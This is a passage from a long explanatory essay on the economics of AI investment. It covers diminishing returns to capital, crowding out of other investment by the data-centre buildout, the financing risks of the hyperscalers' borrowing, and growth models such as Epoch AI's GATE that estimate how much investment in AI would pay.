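Output ends up more than a third higher, but most of the gain goes to maintaining the larger stock of capital. Consumption takes 38 years to get back to where it would otherwise have been, and ends up only 4% above that level. Few voters would accept this, and private investors wouldn't choose it either, since their returns would fall by more than four-fifths.

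The same formula explains why China could invest so much more without returns collapsing at once. At growth of 9% a year, an investment rate of 43% supports capital worth only 3.1 years of output. An economy growing at 2.5% reaches the same ratio by investing 23%. Even when China was growing fastest, its capital stock was therefore not much larger relative to output than that of the United States is now. A slow-growing country that invested 40% of its output would see much lower returns.

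### Did returns fall in practice?

The Soviet Union is the usual example of heavy investment failing to sustain growth. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment in capital and education. But the Soviet economy had not relied on capital any more than Japan or South Korea had. They argue that Soviet managers found it unusually hard to replace workers with machines, so new machines soon added very little output.

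Economists call the ease of this replacement the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In the usual version of the model, with technology held fixed, the return on capital before wear follows

$$\text{return} \propto \left(\frac{Y}{K}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

If capital grows until output per unit of capital is 30% lower, the return on capital falls by 30% when $\sigma$ is 1 and by 59% when $\sigma$ is 0.4, which is close to some estimates for the Soviet Union.

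This diagnosis depends on poor data. A critique on the blog Nintil cites Beare, who found statistical mistakes in Easterly and Fischer's series and estimated a much higher elasticity after correcting them. If Beare is right, the Soviet slowdown owed less to a glut of capital and more to stagnating productivity. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen ranks the Soviet Union second only to Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century and credits planning with rapid investment and rising consumption. That record is compatible with the later slowdown, because a poor country with many underemployed farm workers can add machines for decades before it runs short of people to operate them.

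In 1992 the economist Alwyn Young compared Singapore, whose investment rate rose from 9% in 1960 to 43% in 1984, with Hong Kong, where it stayed at about 20% (Marginal Revolution's *What happened to Alywn Young's Hong Kong vs. Singapore contrast?* (2012)). Both had grown very fast, so Singapore seemed to have gained little from its extra investment. *The tyranny of numbers* (Young 1995) extended the work to South Korea and Taiwan. After subtracting the growth due to more workers, more schooling and more capital, he found that the remaining productivity growth was no faster than in rich countries and Latin America.

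Krugman's *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* brought these results to a wide audience in 1994 and likened the Asian economies to the Soviet one. He argued that growth by "perspiration, not inspiration", a phrase quoted in The National Interest's *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?*, would have to slow down. The National Interest article reports annual productivity growth of about zero for Singapore, 1.7% for South Korea, 2.1% for Taiwan and 2.3% for Hong Kong.

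Replies to this case partly weakened it. Bhagwati's *Notes on Krugman's Article on Myth of Asian Miracle* (1998) argues that there was a miracle, and that the Asian financial crisis had only created the illusion that diminishing returns had ended it. Bhagwati found the investment itself remarkable, and held that private firms kept it up because exporting gave them markets far larger than their own countries. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh later checked Young's results against the returns capital had earned. In Singapore the return had stayed roughly constant, although Young's numbers imply a large fall, and Hsieh's method puts productivity growth over two percentage points a year higher than Young's estimate.

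Krugman also judged that these economies would not catch up with and overtake the West, according to *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Yasuba, 2001). Singapore's output per person is now higher than America's, but Krugman was right that such investment rates wouldn't last. Singapore's rate has halved since 1984, and South Korea's is down by about a third from its peak.

*The Return to Capital in China* (Bai, Hsieh and Qian, 2006) estimated that capital there returned 25% a year from 1978 to 1993 and about 20% from 1998. A narrower measure that leaves out housing gave 8–12%, with no clear decline. Those are good returns for a country already investing over 40% of GDP, but the study predates the vast building programme that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Roach reports in *China's Economic Ascendancy?* that capital has since grown much faster than output and that the real return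 has declined. He still thinks China has room to invest, because its workers have far less capital each than workers in rich countries. The formula predicts some of the decline even without waste. At an investment rate of 40.6%, a slowdown in growth from 9% to 4.5% raises capital from 2.9 to 4.3 years of output.

GDP is a poor test of whether the money was well spent. A bridge or data centre adds its full construction cost to GDP whether or not anybody uses it. According to Yicai Global, no country is known to correct its accounts afterwards if the project goes unused.

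### How much could go to one industry?

None of these countries put most of its investment into one industry. The Lowy Institute's *China's high investment rate* divides up the totals, measured at constant prices:

| Economy | Business | Public | Housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2015–19 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 45% |
| South Korea, 1976–80 | 15% | 6% | 7% | 28% |
| Taiwan, 1971–75 | 9% | 12% | 5% | 26% |

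American businesses invest almost as large a share of GDP as Chinese ones did. In FRED's series, investment in equipment was 5.4% of GDP in late 2025, investment in software, research and other intellectual property was 5.7% in early 2026, and investment in business structures was 2.7%, for a total of 13.8%. The comparison is rough, because it is hard to say which Chinese state-owned firms count as businesses. Even so, nearly all of the gap between the two countries' investment is in public works and housing. China's 40% is therefore a limited precedent for AI, because most of it went to apartments, railways and roads.

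China's housing boom is the closest to a single-industry precedent in these figures. At 13% of GDP, it took a larger share than British railways did in 1847. China could build that many apartments because it made its own cement and steel and had millions of workers leaving farms. The boom ended in a long property slump, with many apartments unsold or unfinished.

American spending on computing could reach very different levels, depending on which precedent applies:

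| Assumption | Share of US GDP | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, computers and communications equipment now | 2.5% | $840 billion |
| US investment rises to China's rate, and computing keeps its present part of the total | 4.7% | $1.6 trillion |
| Computing takes half of today's business investment | 6.9% | $2.3 trillion |
| Computing takes as much as Chinese housing did | 13% | $4.3 trillion |
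| US investment rises to China's rate, and computing gets all of the increase | 21% | $7 trillion |

The national investment rates rule out very little in this table. They imply a ceiling on total investment of about 45% of GDP, but how much of that could go to AI depends on the supply of chips and power and on the returns investors expect.

The evidence on diminishing returns may not carry over to AI either. Returns fall in Solow's model because machines need people to operate them, and the workforce grows slowly. If AI systems could do the work themselves, a new data centre would add workers as well as machines. The $\sigma$ in the formula for returns would become very large, and the return would hardly fall however much capital the country built. The Soviet Union, Singapore and China all invested in machines that still needed operators, so their records can't show whether this would happen.

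## What gives way when AI takes several percent of GDP?

So far, what has given way is mostly other investment. Private investment outside computing and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1% in 2026, according to Furman, while above-trend spending on AI rose to 1.3%. AI probably caused only part of that fall. The wider economy has changed less than the size of the buildout would suggest, because about three-quarters of the extra money goes on imports.

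### How one boom displaces other spending

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending takes up money, labour or materials and other spending falls as a result. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that AI companies are now crowding out other spending, mainly by raising interest rates. When nearly everyone has a job and lenders have already lent what they have, a company that wants to borrow more has to outbid someone else. Interest rates rise, and some borrowers cancel their plans. Textbooks usually describe this as an effect of government deficits, but a private boom has the same effect.

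AI companies are among the last to give up, because interest is a small part of what chips cost them. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly

$$\text{yearly cost} = \text{price} \times (\text{interest rate} + \text{share that wears out each year})$$

Higher interest rates stop the construction of housing and offices long before they stop data centres, because they raise the yearly cost of long-lived assets by a larger percentage. If rates rise from 5% to 6%, the yearly cost of a chip that lasts six years goes from 21.7% of its price to 22.7%, an increase of about 5%. For an apartment block that lasts fifty years, the yearly cost goes from 7% of its price to 8%, an increase of 14%.

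AI can also displace other spending directly. Building data centres requires electricians, and in August 2025 the economist Neil Dutta warned that the rush could make it harder to build homes (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*). Data centres also compete with other customers for electricity. Their servers use large amounts of memory, the chips that hold data while a processor works on it, and Krugman says the resulting shortage is hurting makers of cars and personal computers. Lenders that have already lent heavily to data centres may also have less to lend to small manufacturers.

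Imports and economic slack can both soften these effects. A server assembled in Mexico around Taiwanese chips takes no American workers away from other jobs until it arrives. In a slump, new spending employs people who had no work, which can even encourage other firms to invest. Only imports are helping the United States at the moment. Furman points out that, by the Federal Reserve's reckoning, the country already had full employment when the boom began, and inflation was too high.

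### Furman's simulation

Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have relied on for forecasts since 1996. The simulation compares the actual economy with one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. The gap between the two opens in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates gradually when output exceeds the economy's capacity or inflation is too high.

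The result depends mostly on imports. Furman assumes that companies import about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction, or 75% overall. Imports don't add to GDP, so only the American part counts:

$$1.3\% \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.3\% \text{ of GDP}$$

In dollars, about $430 billion of extra spending includes some $320 billion of imports, which leaves about $110 billion for American builders and suppliers.

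| Case | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Buildout and the stock market boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Buildout alone, steady at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Buildout alone, growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

The first line nearly matches the import arithmetic because, in the model, extra spending by people who earn more from the buildout roughly offsets the spending that higher interest rates discourage.

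Share prices matter as much as the data centres. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since the launch of ChatGPT. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, largely on things that other Americans produce.

The 75% import share is the assumption most worth testing. Furman thinks the true share could be higher, which would make the effect on GDP smaller still, but it could also be lower. Buildings and power make up about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, and applying Furman's import rates to that mix gives an overall import share of 64%. The direct addition to GDP and the demand for American labour and materials would then each be nearly 0.5% of GDP instead of 0.3%.

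The simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI. It also comes from a single model, which Furman calls a good baseline but not "the definitive truth".

Other estimates look much larger because they measure different things. Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This widely quoted figure is only the growth in that category divided by total GDP growth. Furman said at the time that the economy would probably have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower (Fortune (2025)).

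Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that data centres and chip factories added 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth over three years, but acknowledge that imports may make this estimate too high. Using the national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found a very large boost to demand but a smaller one to GDP. Apricitas estimates that AI investment, after subtracting imports, contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% annualised growth in the third quarter of that year.

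The IMF attributes more growth to AI, partly because it looks at the whole world, which has no imports to subtract. It expected global growth of 3.1% in 2026, with AI investment offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Servers that the US imports from Taiwan add nothing to American GDP, but they do add to Taiwan's, which Apricitas reports had grown by 12.4% since late 2024.

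### Is AI the reason other investment fell?

The fall from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP is worth about $230 billion a year, although the dollar amount still rose by around a tenth, mostly because of inflation. The decline is clearer in construction. Over the past year, after adjusting for building costs, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%. Factory building fell by 22%, and offices and warehouses by 13% each. Construction for power, including oil and gas, grew by 6%, and Furman thinks some of it serves data centres.

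Since the start of 2023, technology investment has risen as a share of GDP while all other investment has fallen, which Krugman considers crowding out. He contrasts this with the 1990s, when both rose because large inflows of foreign money let the United States invest more than it saved.

No such inflow is paying for AI. Net borrowing from abroad roughly equals the trade deficit, and Furman found that the overall deficit has hardly changed. AI imports surged, but the rest of the deficit shrank.

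This means imports absorbed less of the impact of AI spending than the simulation implies. Companies did buy their servers abroad, but Americans roughly offset those purchases by importing less of everything else or exporting more. Tariffs are a likely reason, since they discouraged most imports but exempted computers. Krugman is therefore right that the money for AI came largely from within the country. It is harder to establish whether AI displaced the other investment or used resources that were becoming free anyway.

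Factory building was going to fall anyway, because many of the chip factories prompted by federal subsidies are now complete. Apricitas reports that spending on all factories was below the roughly $270 billion spent on computers, so the past year's 22% drop accounts for at most $60 billion, or a quarter, of the missing $230 billion. Demand for offices has been weak since people began working from home, and companies built too many warehouses during the pandemic.

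Interest rates have also risen for several reasons, and governments would be paying more to borrow this year even without data centre construction. Krugman considers AI the main reason that long-term rates have soared. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says only that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates worldwide. It attributes the rise in British government bond yields mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, and the rise in French yields partly to political and budget worries.

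Data centre construction is too small to have drawn workers away from the whole construction industry. In late 2025 companies were spending about $42 billion a year on data centre buildings. Even if every dollar had displaced a dollar of other construction, this would account for less than a fifth of the $230 billion. Shortages of electricians in Texas or Virginia could still be severe.

The evidence is better for memory and electricity. By the end of 2025, computer memory prices had more than tripled in a year, and computers were getting more expensive at the second-fastest pace on record, although they normally get cheaper. Commercial electricity prices had risen by nearly 7%. These increases came before the war began in February 2026, so the energy shock can't have caused them. AI explains most of the rise in memory prices, since no other customer's demand grew nearly as fast. Its effect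 on electricity prices is smaller and less certain, because utilities were also spending heavily on their grids.

AI may have caused perhaps half of the fall in other investment, but no study has yet separated the causes. Furman's model doesn't settle the question either, because in it the extra servers widen the trade deficit, while the actual deficit stayed about the same.

### Why cash is the nearest limit

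A data center builder can pay more when memory is expensive and wait when a power connection is late, but it has to stop if it runs out of money. The hyperscalers have so far avoided this by borrowing.

| Year | Five hyperscalers' capex | Hyperscalers' bond issues |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | $28 billion (yearly average for 2020–24) |
| 2025 | Over $400 billion | $120 billion |
| 2026 | Over $800 billion | Over $305 billion |

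The capex figures are Van Nieuwerburgh's. In 2026, capex exceeds the five companies' combined operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, for the first time. The bond figures up to 2025 come from Chicago Booth (2026), which notes that the companies "aren't in financial difficulty". The 2026 bond figure is a Bank of England estimate of AI-related bonds, reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), and equals about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With the bonds of chipmakers and data centre operators included, the total is more than the British government borrows.

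Much of the other borrowing doesn't appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows the money and owns the data centre, and the hyperscaler pays it rent. Meta used this arrangement for its Hyperion campus.

The owners of such a company put in little of their own money compared with what it borrows. High Yield Harry reports in the corporate debt newsletter *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* that Hyperion has $2.45 billion of equity and $27.3 billion of loans. If the campus lost more than 8% of its value, the equity would be gone, and lenders would depend on Meta's rent and guarantee.

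Van Nieuwerburgh expects equity to fund about 60% of the whole buildout and debt 40%, with debt covering about 70% of the cost of data centre buildings, according to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. At those shares, a $41 billion campus would carry $16.4 billion of debt. The building and power connection cost $13 billion, of which debt would cover $9.1 billion. The other $7.3 billion of debt must therefore be secured on computing equipment, covering about a quarter of its cost, and those loans are the most likely to outlast the assets they financed.

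Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies rather than through a bank, have become important lenders too. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the funds' loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all their lending. AI companies paid interest 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Lenders therefore considered AI about as risky as the average loan, while shareholders were paying prices based on expectations of extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders or the shareholders may be wrong.

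Researchers at the BIS still judged the risks to the economy "moderate" in January 2026. But by June, the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) was warning of a possible "protracted investment bust". It describes companies racing to spend because each believes that only a few will survive. In its model of such a race, the companies' combined spending can exceed everything the winners earn.

The Bank of England went further on 26 November, calling the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. The Bank put the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion, or 12% of US GDP. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates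 Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, so it is well above what the companies owe today. According to Dow Jones, the Bank warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors came to expect less revenue from AI.

### What if lenders withdrew?

The hyperscalers could keep building for a while because their own businesses still cover most of their capex. Other companies would have to stop sooner. Companies that build data centres to lease would be left with half-finished sites, and BIS notes that their engineering contractors have weak finances. AI developers that depend on investors would struggle to pay for computing, which would reduce the hyperscalers' revenue and give them a reason to cut capex too.

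Imports would reduce the effect of a spending cut on GDP, but by less than they reduced the effect of the increase. If debt pays for 40% of the $430 billion of above-trend spending, losing it would remove about $170 billion. Over half the debt pays for buildings and power, which are mostly American. Using Furman's import rates and the split worked out above, the direct loss of American output would therefore be about $90 billion, or 0.3% of GDP, compared with about $43 billion at the average import share. A credit squeeze would hurt American construction workers more than an equal cut in chip orders would.

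A fall in share prices could do more damage. American shares are worth 226% of GDP, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 20% fall would destroy wealth equal to 45% of GDP. If people spent two cents less for every dollar lost, spending would drop by 0.9% of GDP, compared with 0.5% for the same fall in 2001. Foreigners own some of the shares, so part of the drop in spending would happen abroad.

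| Estimate | What ends | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | Data centre boom and AI share gains | US: −0.5 points in the first year, −0.25 in the second |
| IMF | A moderate fall in AI shares, with tighter credit | World: −0.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Past investment booms | More than −1 point on average |

Furman's figure is "nothing resembling a recession", but it is best read as a lower estimate because it accounts for a reversal of the spending and share gains, not for a freeze in lending. BIS describes how lending could freeze if falling shares made lenders doubt companies' debts in general and private credit funds facing withdrawals stopped lending to small firms unrelated to AI. It also notes that the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms all ended in recessions. However, the dotcom recession was mild, and banking panics or tight money worsened the others.

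In November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England saw little effect on other markets. The Federal Reserve would normally respond to a larger fall by cutting interest rates, but with inflation above its target, it might have to cut them slowly.

### At 3%, 5% and 10% of GDP

The table starts from present spending of 2.5% of GDP, of which 1.2% is ordinary computing. It assumes that the rest all goes to new campuses, at $41 billion per gigawatt, and that 75% of it is spent on imports. The last column assumes that other private investment keeps falling by 0.54 points of GDP for each point that AI spending rises, as it has so far (0.7 divided by 1.3). This attributes the whole fall to AI, so the true effect should be smaller.

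| Computing's share of GDP | Above trend | Imports | American labour and materials | New capacity a year | Other private investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (now) | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 10 GW | 16.1% |
| 3% | 1.8% | 1.35% | 0.45% | 14 GW | 15.8% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 2.85% | 0.95% | 31 GW | 14.8% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 6.6% | 2.2% | 71 GW | 12.1% |

If AI spending reached 3% of GDP, most Americans would notice little beyond higher electricity bills and laptop prices. Spending could reach that level in 2027 if lenders are willing to finance it, and the Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more outside finance next year.

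At 5% of GDP, power becomes the main physical problem. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 homes, so adding 31 GW a year would be like connecting 26 million homes. BIS reports that makers of the gas turbines used in export terminals already have orders for the next three to five years. In *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor also raise concerns about batteries, transformers and skilled workers. Companies could ease the power shortage by running their own generators, but those also need turbines.

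At 10% of GDP, AI spending would strain the whole economy. AI imports would come to $2.2 trillion a year, compared with an annual rate of about $3.1 trillion for all American goods imports in late 2025. Foreigners would have to lend the United States more than they did in 2006, when the trade deficit peaked at under 6% of GDP, or Americans would have to give up most of their other imports. If debt still paid for 40% of the above-trend spending, it would require $1.2 trillion of new loans a year, equal to nearly a third of this year's borrowing by all companies with good credit ratings. A fall in other investment of four percentage points of GDP would be larger than the collapse in home building between 2006 and 2008.

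Memory and advanced chips would run short before any of this, since they are short already and new factories take years to build. Electricity is short too, but its price has risen only 7% while the price of memory has tripled. Regulators hold many power prices down, so the shortage appears as a queue for grid connections instead. Construction workers can move between sites and trades, so a shortage of them would mostly raise wages and delay other buildings.

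How fast spending rises matters more for these inputs than the level it reaches. If AI spending took ten years to reach 5% of GDP, manufacturers could build the chip plants and turbine factories along the way, but if it took two, much of the money would go to higher prices. The IMF's main forecast instead assumes that AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The IMF also tested a case with a bigger buildout and earlier, larger productivity gains, which left world GDP only 0.6% higher by 2029, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). A gain of that size would replace little of what a buildout of 5% or 10% of GDP took from other uses.

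## How much would it pay to invest if AI transformed the economy?

If AI could eventually do all the work that people are now paid for, investing trillions of dollars a year in it could pay off even if success were unlikely. In a simulation from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the best amount to invest in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The best-known low estimate of AI's benefits would justify only about half of the $1 trillion or so that companies are spending worldwide in 2026. The two amounts differ by a factor of nearly 50, mainly because of different assumptions about how much work AI will take over.

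### What a head start is worth

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. Suppose that AI will one day do all of their work, and that this is worth as much to the world as their pay. Bringing that day forward by a single month would then be worth about $4 trillion. But an investment made now has only a chance of doing this, and the benefit comes later, so its present value is

$$V = \frac{p \times a \times \$50 \text{ trillion}}{(1+r)^{T}}$$

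Here $p$ is the probability that the investment works, $a$ is the number of years by which it brings automation forward, $T$ is the number of years until automation arrives, and $r$ is the discount rate, the yearly return the money could have earned elsewhere. The first row of the table assumes a 10% chance of bringing automation forward by one year, a ten-year wait and a discount rate of 5%. The other rows use the same values except where stated.

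| Assumption | Present value |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $3.1 trillion |
| 50% chance of success | $15 trillion |
| 1% chance of success | $310 billion |
| One month gained instead of a year | $260 billion |
| Twenty-year wait | $1.9 trillion |
| 15% discount rate | $1.2 trillion |
| 1% chance, twenty-year wait and 15% discount rate | $31 billion |

With the other starting assumptions unchanged, spending $1 trillion breaks even if the probability that AI transforms the economy is just over 3%. The low threshold makes the argument attractive, but the argument is weak because nobody can measure whether the probability is 3% or 0.3%.

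The $50 trillion is only a rough estimate of the possible gain. If a machine replaces a worker at the same cost, the owner gains what the worker loses, and the world is richer only if the worker then does something else of value. But an economy with far more digital workers than human ones could produce much more than today's. Investors also need better odds if they keep only part of the benefit. If they keep a tenth, they need a 33% chance of success to justify the same $1 trillion.

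The example also treats the investment as a single choice. The first trillion dollars might bring the transformation forward by a year, but the twenty-fifth would gain much less time because chip factories can't expand fast enough to keep up with the spending. A model has to include those limits to find the best total investment.

### From investment to automation and back

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy to estimate how much it would pay to invest in AI. In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates work, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more investment.

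The stock of computing hardware, $Q$, grows with purchases and shrinks as chips wear out or become obsolete:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = iH - \delta Q, \qquad C = Q \times S$$

Here $i$ is spending on new hardware at normal prices, $H$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, and $\delta$ is the share of the stock lost each year, about 30%. $S$ measures the efficiency of AI software, so $C$, which Epoch AI calls effective compute, counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Research improves both $H$ and $S$, by amounts that depend on how much the world spends on it and how advanced the technology already is. Software advances improve every chip already installed, unlike hardware advances, which affect only new chips.

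Buying hardware quickly costs more. If $x$ is the yearly rate of new purchases relative to the existing stock, the average price rises above normal by a factor of

$$\frac{(1 + ax)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a x}$$

where $a$ and $\chi$ set how severe the shortages are. Epoch AI considers values of $\chi$ above 2. With $a = 1$ and $\chi = 3$, chosen only for illustration, buying a tenth of the existing stock in a year adds 10% to the price. Buying as much as the whole stock multiplies the price by 2.3, and buying three times the stock multiplies it by 7.

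The next step turns computing power into automation. Training a model on more compute lets it do more kinds of work, and the share of tasks it can do, $f$, rises with the logarithm of compute:

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log(C_T / C_{\text{start}})}{\log(C_{\text{full}} / C_{\text{start}})}$$

$C_T$ is the compute used in the largest training run, and $f_0$ is the share of tasks already automated. Automation starts to rise at $C_{\text{start}}$ and is complete at $C_{\text{full}}$. If $C_{\text{full}}$ were 100 million times $C_{\text{start}}$, each tenfold increase in compute between them would automate another eighth of the tasks not yet automated at $C_{\text{start}}$. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. In the paper's example, using 100 times as much compute to run a model on a task extends its abilities as much as using ten times as much compute to train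 it.

The compute left after training runs "digital workers". Each one does as much of a task as one person, and the number on any task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute that one worker needs. GATE then combines human and digital labour:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^f (L_i + N_i)^{\rho}\,di + \int_f^1 L_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha-\mu}{\rho}} K^{\alpha} F^{\mu}$$

$L_i$ and $N_i$ are the human and digital workers on task $i$, $K$ is ordinary capital, $F$ is land and other inputs in fixed supply, and $A$ is other technology, which stays constant. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\mu$ set how much capital and land matter. Because $\rho$ is negative, a huge supply of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, which economists call a Baumol effect.

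A simple case shows how tight this bottleneck is. Suppose there are unlimited digital workers for 30% of tasks and everyone who did those tasks moves to the other 70%. With GATE's default of $\rho = -0.65$, the economy's effective labour rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{1-\rho}{-\rho}} = \left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{2.54} \approx 2.5$$

When AI does 50% of tasks, the factor is 5.8. The remaining human work limits growth, but the limit is well above what a normal economy reaches in a decade.

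Finally, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment so as to make people as well off as possible over all future years:

$$\max \int_0^{\infty} e^{-(\beta - n)t}\,\frac{c^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta}\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad Lc + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K \le Y$$

Here $c$ is consumption per person and $L$ is the population, which grows at rate $n$. $\beta$ measures impatience, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Investment is split among computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. A planner who expects people to be many times richer soon has a reason to consume more now, but investment in GATE is still enormous because the return from automating everything sooner outweighs that reason.

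### GATE's results, and how far to trust them

In March 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best level of investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the actual level at the time. Its model's default settings gave 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI called unrealistic. The $25 trillion estimate that Potlogea and Ho published three months later was equal to 24% of world output.

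Actual AI investment has since risen to about 0.8% of world GDP, still only a thirtieth of GATE's 24%. If the earlier comparison used a similar measure, the share has roughly quadrupled in under two years.

Potlogea and Ho tested whether more realistic assumptions would bring the figure down:

| Assumptions | Best initial AI investment, share of world output |
|---|---|
| Default | 24% |
| Research benefits mostly go to others | Barely changed |
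| The same, and a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | About 15% |

In GATE's equations, the adjustment in the second line lowers only the expected return on research, by a factor of ten, and not the return on buying chips, where most of the money goes. The result therefore can't show that investors would spend nearly as much if customers kept most of the benefit from AI.

The uncertainty test is also optimistic, since it still assumes a 50% chance of full automation. Someone who thought the chance was 2% would presumably invest much less, but Potlogea and Ho don't report that case.

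GATE's growth figures are just as extreme. Under its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, and by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They then added a further obstacle to growth by assuming that workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three adjustments, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as in the best years of the East Asian economies.

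In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth that fast in 2027 at about one in a thousand. For the whole economy to grow by more than a fifth, housing, clinical trials and mining would all have to speed up, and they can't all do so within two years. Benzell and Fradkin also object that Epoch AI assumed the curve linking compute to automation instead of deriving it from evidence. Benzell wondered where the starting figure of 10% of tasks automated came from. The technical paper explains that Epoch AI chose the share that makes the model's spending on computing match the real economy's. That is a reasonable way to start the simulation, but it doesn't show how fast automation will spread afterwards.

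A more damaging objection from Benzell is that GATE uses one value of $\rho$ for every pair of tasks, so trimming hedges and driving buses can replace each other as easily as any other two jobs can. The gain from automation depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace each other. In the simple case above, automating 30% of tasks raised effective labour by 150%. If tasks were needed in fixed proportions, the gain would be 43% when workers could change jobs and nothing when they couldn't.

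GATE also has only one kind of household, so when income moves from wages to profits, the same people still spend it. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* explores what happens if owners spend less of their income than workers do. As AI takes over more work, income shifts from workers to owners, companies lose customers, and automating the next task may no longer be profitable. In that scenario, growth speeds up at first, then falls below its old trend of 2% a year.

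GATE also leaves out some effects that would raise its estimates, such as AI's effect on research outside computing, which many economists expect to be the main benefit. In its user guide, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on their assumptions, not as forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. The $25 trillion figure shows that a standard growth model can justify investment far above today's level if full automation is likely and near, but it doesn't show that either condition holds.

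### Working backwards from what companies spend

Wachter and Wachter take the investment as given and ask what companies must expect for it to make sense, rather than assuming what AI will do and calculating the best investment.

Their condition is that a firm keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just what it costs to own:

$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha} = r + \delta$$

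$K$ is the stock of equipment, $z$ is productivity and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, assumed to be one third. Investors require a return $r$ of 15%, and a fraction $\delta$ of the equipment, one quarter, wears out each year, so every dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. If $r$ and $\delta$ don't change, the best $K$ is proportional to $z$. A company that wants 2.7 times as much equipment must therefore believe productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

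The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced what wore out, they had equipment worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Some of this replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest enlarges the stock. If $m$ is the factor by which the stock grows, then

$$2{,}452 = 620\,(0.25 + m - 1 + 0.75m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 2.7$$

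The 0.25 is the first year's wear on the old stock, and the $0.75m$ is three years' wear on the new one.

The value of $m$ depends on what counts as AI equipment and how long it lasts. With a six-year life instead of four, $m$ falls to 2.3. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and that part stayed constant, $m$ rises to 4.4. Cheaper finance can't explain much of the boom, since lowering the required return from 15% to 10% would raise the desired stock by only 22%.

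Because these companies started out as about 3% of the economy, a 2.7-fold jump in their productivity raises US GDP by only about 5%. Wachter and Wachter get their higher estimates by assuming that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of another jump of the same size:

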